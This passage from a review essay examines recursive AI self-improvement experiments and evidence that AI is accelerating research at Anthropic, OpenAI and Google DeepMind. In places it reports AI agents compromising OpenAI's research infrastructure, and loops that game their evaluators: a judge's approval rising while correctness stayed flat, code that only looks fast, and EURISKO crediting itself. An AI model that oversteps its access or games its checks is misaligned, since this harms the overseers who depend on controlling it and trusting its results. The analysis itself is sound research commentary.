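Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra check before the model could submit an edit. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The two best edits raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 4.0 and 6.6 points. The better one increased one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, which let more answers finish in time.

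Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on each other. Three unrelated edits would appear in ascending order of accuracy one time in six by chance. The gain also depends partly on the limit on answer length, and may be smaller with a higher limit.

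Zhang and Li let a model's edits to its own weights build on each other. In each generation, the 27-billion-parameter model wrote eight candidate edits. Zhang and Li tested each one on 500 problems that the model couldn't read and merged the best edit if it improved the score. The edited model then wrote the next eight.

| Generation | Gain on the problems used to choose edits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 points |
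| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 |
| Total | 2.50 |

On a separate set of test problems, the total gain was only 1.45 points, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. Some shortfall was likely because picking the best of eight noisy scores exaggerates the gain. The steps are too small and uneven to give a useful estimate of k. Even steady gains wouldn't have shown that the model was becoming a better editor, since later generations could also read the record of earlier attempts.

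### Changes to stored instructions and skills

In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) present a system that changes only its stored text, not the model or the harness. This text consists of instructions, notes on past attempts, and skills, which are guides that the model loads when it needs them. They tested the system on the records of an invented law firm, with 9,288 files and 250 questions. One question required finding the latest signed takeover agreement with a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from looking for other buyers.

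Recursa first read the files, wrote summaries and practised on questions it had made up. This is roughly how Lenat hoped Cyc would learn, except that a language model can already read. The preparation reduced the text the model had to process per question by about a fifth to a quarter, but barely changed how many questions it got completely right.

The system then divided 150 training questions by topic among several copies of the agent. Each copy attempted its questions, studied the feedback on its failures and edited the skills. It kept an edit only if the edit fixed failures without causing new ones. The system merged the edits from all the copies and ran further rounds.

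| Completely correct answers to 100 new questions | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 30% | 35% |
| After reading and practice | 33% | 34% |
| After learning with a single agent | 43% | 37% |
| After learning with several agents | 55% | 46% |

These are large gains, and some of the lessons are easy to understand. Before learning, one model accepted a clause only if its heading was "No-Shop". Afterwards, it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", and judged each clause by what it prohibited.

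Zhu and colleagues ran the system for five rounds, but their best reported results came from the second round for DeepSeek and the first for Qwen. DeepSeek's second-round version did worse than its first on the training questions but better on the test questions. If Zhu and colleagues chose it for its test score, 55% is slightly too high. A language model also marked all the answers, so the system could have raised its scores on both sets of questions by learning to produce answers that this model scores highly.

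### AlphaEvolve compared with EURISKO

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves algorithms, including some that AI companies use to train and run their models. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. AlphaEvolve prompts a language model with some of the better programs so far, and the model proposes changes to the code. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the new programs and adds the promising ones to the pool it uses for later prompts.

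*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries feed back into AI development. Google reported that one of these discoveries sped up an important calculation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which reduced total training time by 1%. This forms a loop because Gemini models also propose AlphaEvolve's changes, but a 1% reduction in training time makes very little difference to the next model that proposes them.

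AlphaEvolve's method is similar to the one EURISKO used to design fleets, but nearly every part is different.

| Part of the loop | EURISKO | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What proposes changes | Heuristics that substitute, delete or generalise small pieces of Lisp | Language models that have learned from a great deal of human code |
| What judges them | Simulators in some fields, worth scores that its own rules could alter, and Lenat | A scoring program that people write and the loop can't change |
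| What it keeps | Concepts and heuristics, including heuristics for making heuristics | A pool of programs for the task |
| Whether the improver changes during a run | Yes | No, apart from the examples in its prompts |

AlphaEvolve is therefore less recursive than EURISKO. It produces useful results because its proposals are better and because it can't give itself unearned credit the way EURISKO's H59 did. Ren and colleagues say that the need for a reliable evaluator, which EURISKO met by relying on its user, is still a problem for current agents. AlphaEvolve avoids the problem by working only on tasks that a program can score.

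### Whether language models propose better changes

A language model can make changes that run to many lines and still work, such as the new search strategy in AIDE², whereas EURISKO's edits were simple. But a good result from such a loop doesn't show how much the model contributed, since a simpler search with the same evaluator might have found something just as good. Dietterich raised the same doubt about AM.

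Loops that use models of different sizes provide some evidence. Fan and colleagues gave four sizes of one model the same task and tools. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, made no edit. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion model withdrew its edits after they reduced its score to zero, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Only the 27-billion model measured what was going wrong and chose its edits accordingly.

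STOP, a 2024 system in which a language model rewrites the program that improves other programs, had a similar result. Chen and colleagues report that the rewritten improver helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Both results are what we would expect if EURISKO stalled because its improver was too weak. But these are only two small experiments, and Fan and colleagues ran each of the smaller models only once on its own weights.

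*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a language-model agent edited a single file of training code and tested each version for five minutes. Its edits mostly adjusted numerical settings, and standard automatic search methods did this better.

Chi and colleagues designed a benchmark to test whether agents can improve how a model learns. Such improvements matter more for self-improvement because they carry over to later models. They gave agents ten research codebases, each with a working method for training or modifying a model. An agent had four hours on one graphics processor to change the code. The benchmark then ran the code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the resulting model with a test the agent couldn't access.

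On the benchmark's scale, 0 is a useless model, 0.1 is the result of the original method and 1 is a perfect score. The average over 290 attempts by six AI systems was 0.166, and the best system averaged 0.250. Of these attempts, 124 did worse than the original method. The scale understates progress because a perfect score is often out of reach. For one task, it would require a model that predicts every word with complete certainty.

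Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 only adjusted things like running time and numerical settings, and their average score was 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns and averaged 0.226. When agents spent more effort on reasoning, the share that made such changes to learning rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that most agents don't attempt the changes that help most. However, part of the difference in scores may come from the extra effort, which could make any change more likely to work.

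So language models supply many of the useful variations that EURISKO lacked, at least if they are capable enough. Nobody has compared a language model with EURISKO's operations on the same problem, although Lenat's recovered code should make this possible.

### The cost of checking changes

Proposing a change to an AI system now takes little effort, but finding out whether it helps often takes a lot. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this effort in tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. They gave agents a series of programming tasks and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. They counted the tokens spent on the tasks and on self-improvement, including failed attempts.

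The simplest method was a single note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the agent revised the note in light of any failures, without testing whether the revision helped. The other methods rewrote the harness or built up skills, and most of them tested each change by repeating earlier tasks. These are the results for one of the two models on a series of 89 tasks:

| Method | Tasks solved | Total tokens |
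|---|---|---|
| No learning | 69.7% | 186 million |
| Simple note | 78.7% | 215 million |
| Meta-Harness (rewrites the harness) | 77.5% | 763 million |
| RRSI (rewrites the harness, with limits to prevent overfitting) | 74.2% | 606 million |
| EvoSkill (builds a set of skills) | 71.9% | 899 million |

Across both models and two series of tasks, the note did at least as well as every other method. It used on average 66–71% fewer tokens than the three token-heavy methods. Testing changes accounted for 75–94% of the tokens those three used for self-improvement. In the series of 89 tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skills it already had and 182 million to do the tasks.

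With every method except the note, the agent used between 24% and 64% of its self-improvement tokens on changes that played no part in later tasks. Soar also learned many rules it never used, but most of the computation now goes into testing new changes rather than searching through old ones.

The note's lead in accuracy, 78.7% to 77.5%, is only one task out of 89. The comparison of token use also depends on how long people use the improved agent. Meta-Harness used 30 million fewer tokens than the note on the tasks, but 578 million on self-improvement. If that saving continued and the agent stopped updating, it would make up for the tokens used on self-improvement after about 1,700 tasks. One user would take a long time to run that many, but a company with millions of customers would reach that number quickly.

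The expense of checking matters even more in tests of the improver. Srikanth and colleagues say a conclusive swap test for AIDE² would have been prohibitively expensive, because every run of the outer loop contains many runs of the inner one. This is a small-scale version of the bottleneck that a fixed supply of computing creates in the growth models.

### Gains that shrink or aren't real

Several loops improved quickly and then levelled off. ECG-RSI improves the training data for a model that reads heart traces. Chen and colleagues report that its three rounds produced gains of 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on seven outside benchmarks. Each later gain was less than a quarter of the one before, close to the k of 0.2 for Yudkowsky's compiler. Scores on three of the seven benchmarks fell in the last round. Another system, DataFoundry, did best after two rounds, and its score on finance questions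 fell from 66.1 to 58.3 in the third.

These results are compatible with a general limit, but we would also expect them if a fixed model had run out of easy improvements on a particular task, or if scores were close to the maximum. Testing the later improver on a new problem would help distinguish these explanations.

In other loops, the score rose with little or no real improvement. Chen and colleagues found 24 studies whose own experiments showed some gains carrying over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. In another study, a model learned from its own judge. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed at 20%. A robotics system went through 123 rounds of accepted changes without once succeeding at its target task. People also had to repair its harness about twice for every skill change it accepted, so it relied on human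 help much as EURISKO had.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that models can train themselves where answers are easy to check, as in code and mathematics, but get worse where answers are hard to check. This fits the theory about models that learn only from their own output.

More optimisation doesn't always lead to more cheating. Srikanth and colleagues counted how often their agents wrote code that looked fast in a simple test but lost the advantage in real use. The initial agent did this in 55% of cases and the final one in 32%, although AIDE² had never selected for honesty. There were only 38 cases, so the fall was from about 21 to 12. The final agent also included a fix for a scoring script that had crashed whenever one test case failed. The fix was useful, but it may account for part of the agent's higher grade.

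### How much support each claim has

Chen and colleagues checked how often researchers run the tests that their claims require. They searched for papers on recursive self-improvement up to October 2026 and found 173, of which 114 described a working loop and reported results. Ninety of those 114 papers described their own system as recursively self-improving.

| Claim | Test that Chen and colleagues looked for | Studies that reported it |
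|---|---|---|
| Better product | Tasks that played no part in choosing the changes | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Accumulation | Outside scores for successive rounds | 27 of the 45 that made the claim (60%) |
| Repeatability | Outside scores for at least two runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Better improver | An earlier and a later improver with the same start and equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that made the claim (15%) |
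| Compounding | Repeated swap tests | Not counted |

The true figures may be lower. An AI assistant did the first round of coding, and an independent person then coded a random sample of the papers. They disagreed 177 times, and a third reader sided with the person in 174 of those cases. In the corrected sample, 45% of the self-described recursive systems had a proper test of the product and 14% had audited reruns. The census also covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. A missing test doesn't show that a loop failed.

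There is now good evidence that these loops can yield a better product on tasks with automatic checks. AIDE² and Fan and colleagues' self-editing model both improved on problems that were not used in the loop. Recursa shows that a similar gain is possible on legal questions, though the marking there is less certain. There is some evidence that gains accumulate over a few rounds, but they often stop early. Repeatability is poorly tested, since 73% of the studies reported a single run or didn't say how many they did.

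There is some evidence for better improvers. Of the 26 studies that claimed one, 23 reported some kind of comparison, and the new process did better in 22 of them. But many of these compared a loop whose improver could change with one whose improver was frozen, and the two improvers soon had different systems to work on. The four proper swap tests found the following:

- **MetaRSI**, which proposes ways to train language models, gained 7.2 points with its updated improver and 4.9 with the original.
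- **Sivia**, which learns how to update skills, did better with the learned method than with its initial one.
- **MASS**, in which one model is agent, evaluator and optimiser, did better with its next-generation model. However, its overall gains came from AI judges, and it made no progress on two benchmarks that ran actual tests.
- **STOP** had mixed results, which depended on the language model.

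AIDE² isn't among the four because its developers didn't claim to have produced a better improver. Its inconclusive result should still count, since it comes from one of the more careful tests.

MetaRSI's result is the clearest sign that a system can get better at improving. Its updated improver gained almost 50% more than the original from the same starting point. But Yudkowsky's compiler would also pass one such test before levelling off. Two other studies compared improvers from several successive rounds on the same starting system, which is closer to what a test of compounding needs. The later improvers did better, but neither study reported that the budgets were equal. There is therefore no good experimental evidence yet that improvers' gains grow over successive rounds, and none of these experiments gives a reliable value for k.

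## What AI companies observe when AI does AI research

The experiments in the previous section each changed one part of an AI system, such as its harness or its weights, but an AI company can change every part. It trains new models, rewrites its training code, collects data, hires people and buys computers, and its current models now help with much of this work. If we count the whole company as the system, the improver is the staff and their models, and the evaluator is a mix of benchmarks, experiments and human judgement.

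### The company as the system

At AI companies, a model helps people build another model that replaces it, which is very different from a program rewriting its own code. A company can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, such as buying more computers. Its models would then probably improve even if they contributed nothing to the research, so better models alone are poor evidence about k.

The comparison with the old projects is still fair, because people helped improve those too. Lenat removed EURISKO's bad heuristics in the mornings, Doorenbos rewrote Soar's matcher, and Cyc's staff wrote over a thousand special-purpose reasoners. Cycorp is probably the closest match to today's AI companies, since its staff used Cyc to help add knowledge to Cyc. If human help means that today's AI companies aren't a test of self-improvement, then Cyc and EURISKO weren't either.

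People still have to step in when something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that the company shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Lenat did something similar on a tiny scale when he made part of EURISKO's code something the program could not modify.

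### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, examined the company's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who also held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

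In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

Part of the evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Bot Mutiny give these results:

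| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the index | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The interval around 1.9 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to the company tuning its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

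METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff did not agree on AI's share. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. If the pace rose only to 1.4, the lower estimate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3.

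Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still report its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. It saw records of unreleased models but did not ask to try them and was not offered access. We therefore have an outside group's informed judgement and one public measurement, which is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a near tripling.

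### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This share is one of three measures that Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two are how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

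The rise is striking, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it. A model that overrates its contribution, or can't recognise which decisions mattered, would distort the result. The share also depends on how much extra work AI makes worthwhile. Suppose people lead 100 projects, and Claude adds 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude then leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, although the original 100 are going no faster.

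By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) put this median at $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day.

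The November post also reported that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

The time this saves depends partly on how long people take to check the results. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails.

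| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times |
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.09 |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 |

With these made-up checking times, agents were barely worth using in March and quite useful by October. The table doesn't account for failed attempts that are still partly useful, or for researchers who run several agents at once. It also doesn't account for changes in the tasks. Researchers probably give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would keep the success rate down even as the agents became more useful.

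### Tasks that are easy to check

OpenAI's September figures came from an AI classifier that judged whether agents had succeeded. The company excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes, so the success rates cover the work that is easiest to check. Even among these sessions, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

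METR's estimate is also limited to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) left out this condition when it summarised the estimate as Anthropic developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Deciding which experiment to run, or whether an odd result is worth pursuing, is much harder to grade.

The difference matters for recursive self-improvement because the remaining human work can become the bottleneck. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort. It also warns that overall progress probably won't match the pace of its figures for code and experiments. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had more computing power by then.

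But checkable work is still a large part of building a model. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. OpenAI's researchers also ask colleagues for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help people fix their experiments.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

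Several estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers start from the amount of code they write. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its code output had risen eightfold. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive.

Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and research output depends equally on code and on everything else. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If code and other work had to grow in fixed proportion, even instant coding would only double output, because the researcher could at most double the time spent on everything else. Eight times the code would then be no more useful than twice as much. Kwa takes the eightfold rise in code as a sign that more code can partly substitute for other work.

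Kwa's argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One objection is that a team may test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Similarly, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately, because people may use AI to quickly do many extra tasks that weren't worth much.

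Even a real doubling of research productivity would speed up progress by much less than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

A model's capabilities depend on software and training compute. Suppose each has been contributing one unit of progress a year. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, doubling yearly progress from two units to four requires three units from software, which would have to improve three times as fast. If software had contributed two-thirds of past progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

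If computing power for experiments matters as much as researchers do, as in one of the growth models above, the rate of software improvement rises only with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple it. The table below applies the same assumptions to other figures, with software and training compute contributing equally.

| Researchers' speed | Rate of software improvement | Overall pace |
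|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.8 (Kwa's calculation) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 (Anthropic staff's own estimate) | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Cotra puts the required speed-up at roughly four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about how much AI contributed. After months of rapid progress, Cotra suggests about ten times, because the easiest improvements would run out sooner. A tenfold speed-up is more like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day than like having ten times the staff, who would get in each other's way.

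If METR is right about the doubling, AI is making a far larger difference inside Anthropic than "doubling" suggests. But anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up implausible has reason to think that the estimate of a doubling is too high or that AI isn't the main cause. Kwa's calculation would support an overall pace of only about 1.3 times the old one, although it used earlier data and assumed that AI helped only with code.

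Cotra notes that the staff's estimate of 12 fits the required speed-up surprisingly well. The estimate came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. I would give the match little weight, since people are bad at making such estimates.

In METR's 2025 trial, which Willison describes, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

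Those tools are long out of date, but newer estimates also have problems. When METR (2026) tried to run a larger trial, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. Surveys are easier to run, but METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes such a survey as "mostly capturing vibes".

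### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), a Decrypt article, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One Gemini model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

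Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International, which reported the interview, used the term to mean AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements may be true. If Google DeepMind's researchers work twice as fast, Cotra's assumptions imply an overall pace only 1.2 times the old one, which would be hard to detect in a noisy index. AI help could also be keeping progress steady, since a company might need more and more help just to maintain its old pace if improvements are getting harder to find. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about newer models than the October report covered, or may have been more enthusiastic in an interview.

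The difference from Anthropic is harder to explain. Anthropic may rely on AI more, or face fewer obstacles in other parts of its research. It also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may make its later acceleration look larger than it is. The companies use different indexes, and METR's estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. A modest acceleration at Anthropic and a slight, undetected one at Google DeepMind would fit most of the published figures.

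### The case for doubt

The pace of progress can change for reasons other than AI doing research. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best public models had since gained 14 points a year, while models without reasoning gained only 6. One new method can therefore more than double the pace, and people developed this one before AI could do much of the research.

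A sceptic can explain Anthropic's recent results in a similar way. Among its public models, most of the acceleration looks like a single jump with Mythos, a 2026 model. If Mythos was just unusually successful, progress might soon return to its old rate. The public evidence for self-improvement is fairly weak, because it also depends on a slow starting period, benchmarks that favour checkable tasks and a subjective guess about AI's share.

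In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support the idea that Mythos was a fluke, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. Adding more unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and METR found that they made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump. This is a good reply to the fluke explanation, but a lasting change could still come from better methods or more staff. The evidence METR used to separate these causes is largely redacted.

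Another reason for caution is that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company whose product speeds up its own research is attractive to investors. But Anthropic also had a reason to report a low figure, because its safety policy has a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, as Brinsa recounts, it published a report that put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold.

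METR also read a less definite private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. In early November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

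OpenAI's incentives are also mixed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, points out that the company published its September figures just as its chief scientist was calling for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules. We therefore can't correct these companies' figures by assuming they are always exaggerated.

### Whether the gains compound

AI now does a good deal of checkable research work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The data support the claim that Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster than before. AI is a likely cause, but its role is poorly documented. Google DeepMind's figures are a reason not to assume that the same is happening at every company.

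Compounding requires a pace that keeps rising, not just a faster one. Suppose Anthropic's pace before October 2025 was 1. A constant pace of 1.9 over the following year would produce the same total progress as a pace that climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8. In the year after that, the constant pace would produce another 1.9 units of progress, while a pace that kept climbing at the same rate would produce 3.7.

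Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. The public data, including METR's average of 1.9, don't show whether the acceleration compounds. A year also includes only a few generations of models, and Ord's work on generation time implies that the length of each generation limits how quickly gains can build on each other.

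*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how METR dealt with the shortage of computing power for experiments. The finding also doesn't establish that k is above 1, because gains can shrink without any bottleneck, as they do for Yudkowsky's compiler.

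In Cotra's model, improvements keep getting harder to find, so a company that hires at its old rate can sustain a constant doubled pace of progress only if AI contributes more and more. Each AI model could therefore be a better research assistant than the last without progress speeding up any further.

A company could test this more directly with a version of the swap test. It could give matched teams the same research problems and computing budget, with some using its newest model and others the previous one. Developers may refuse to work without AI, but they would probably mind an older model less. Repeating the test for several generations would show whether each new model's advantage over the last was growing. The measurements would have to keep up with the models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this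 is getting harder. None of the three companies has published such a comparison.
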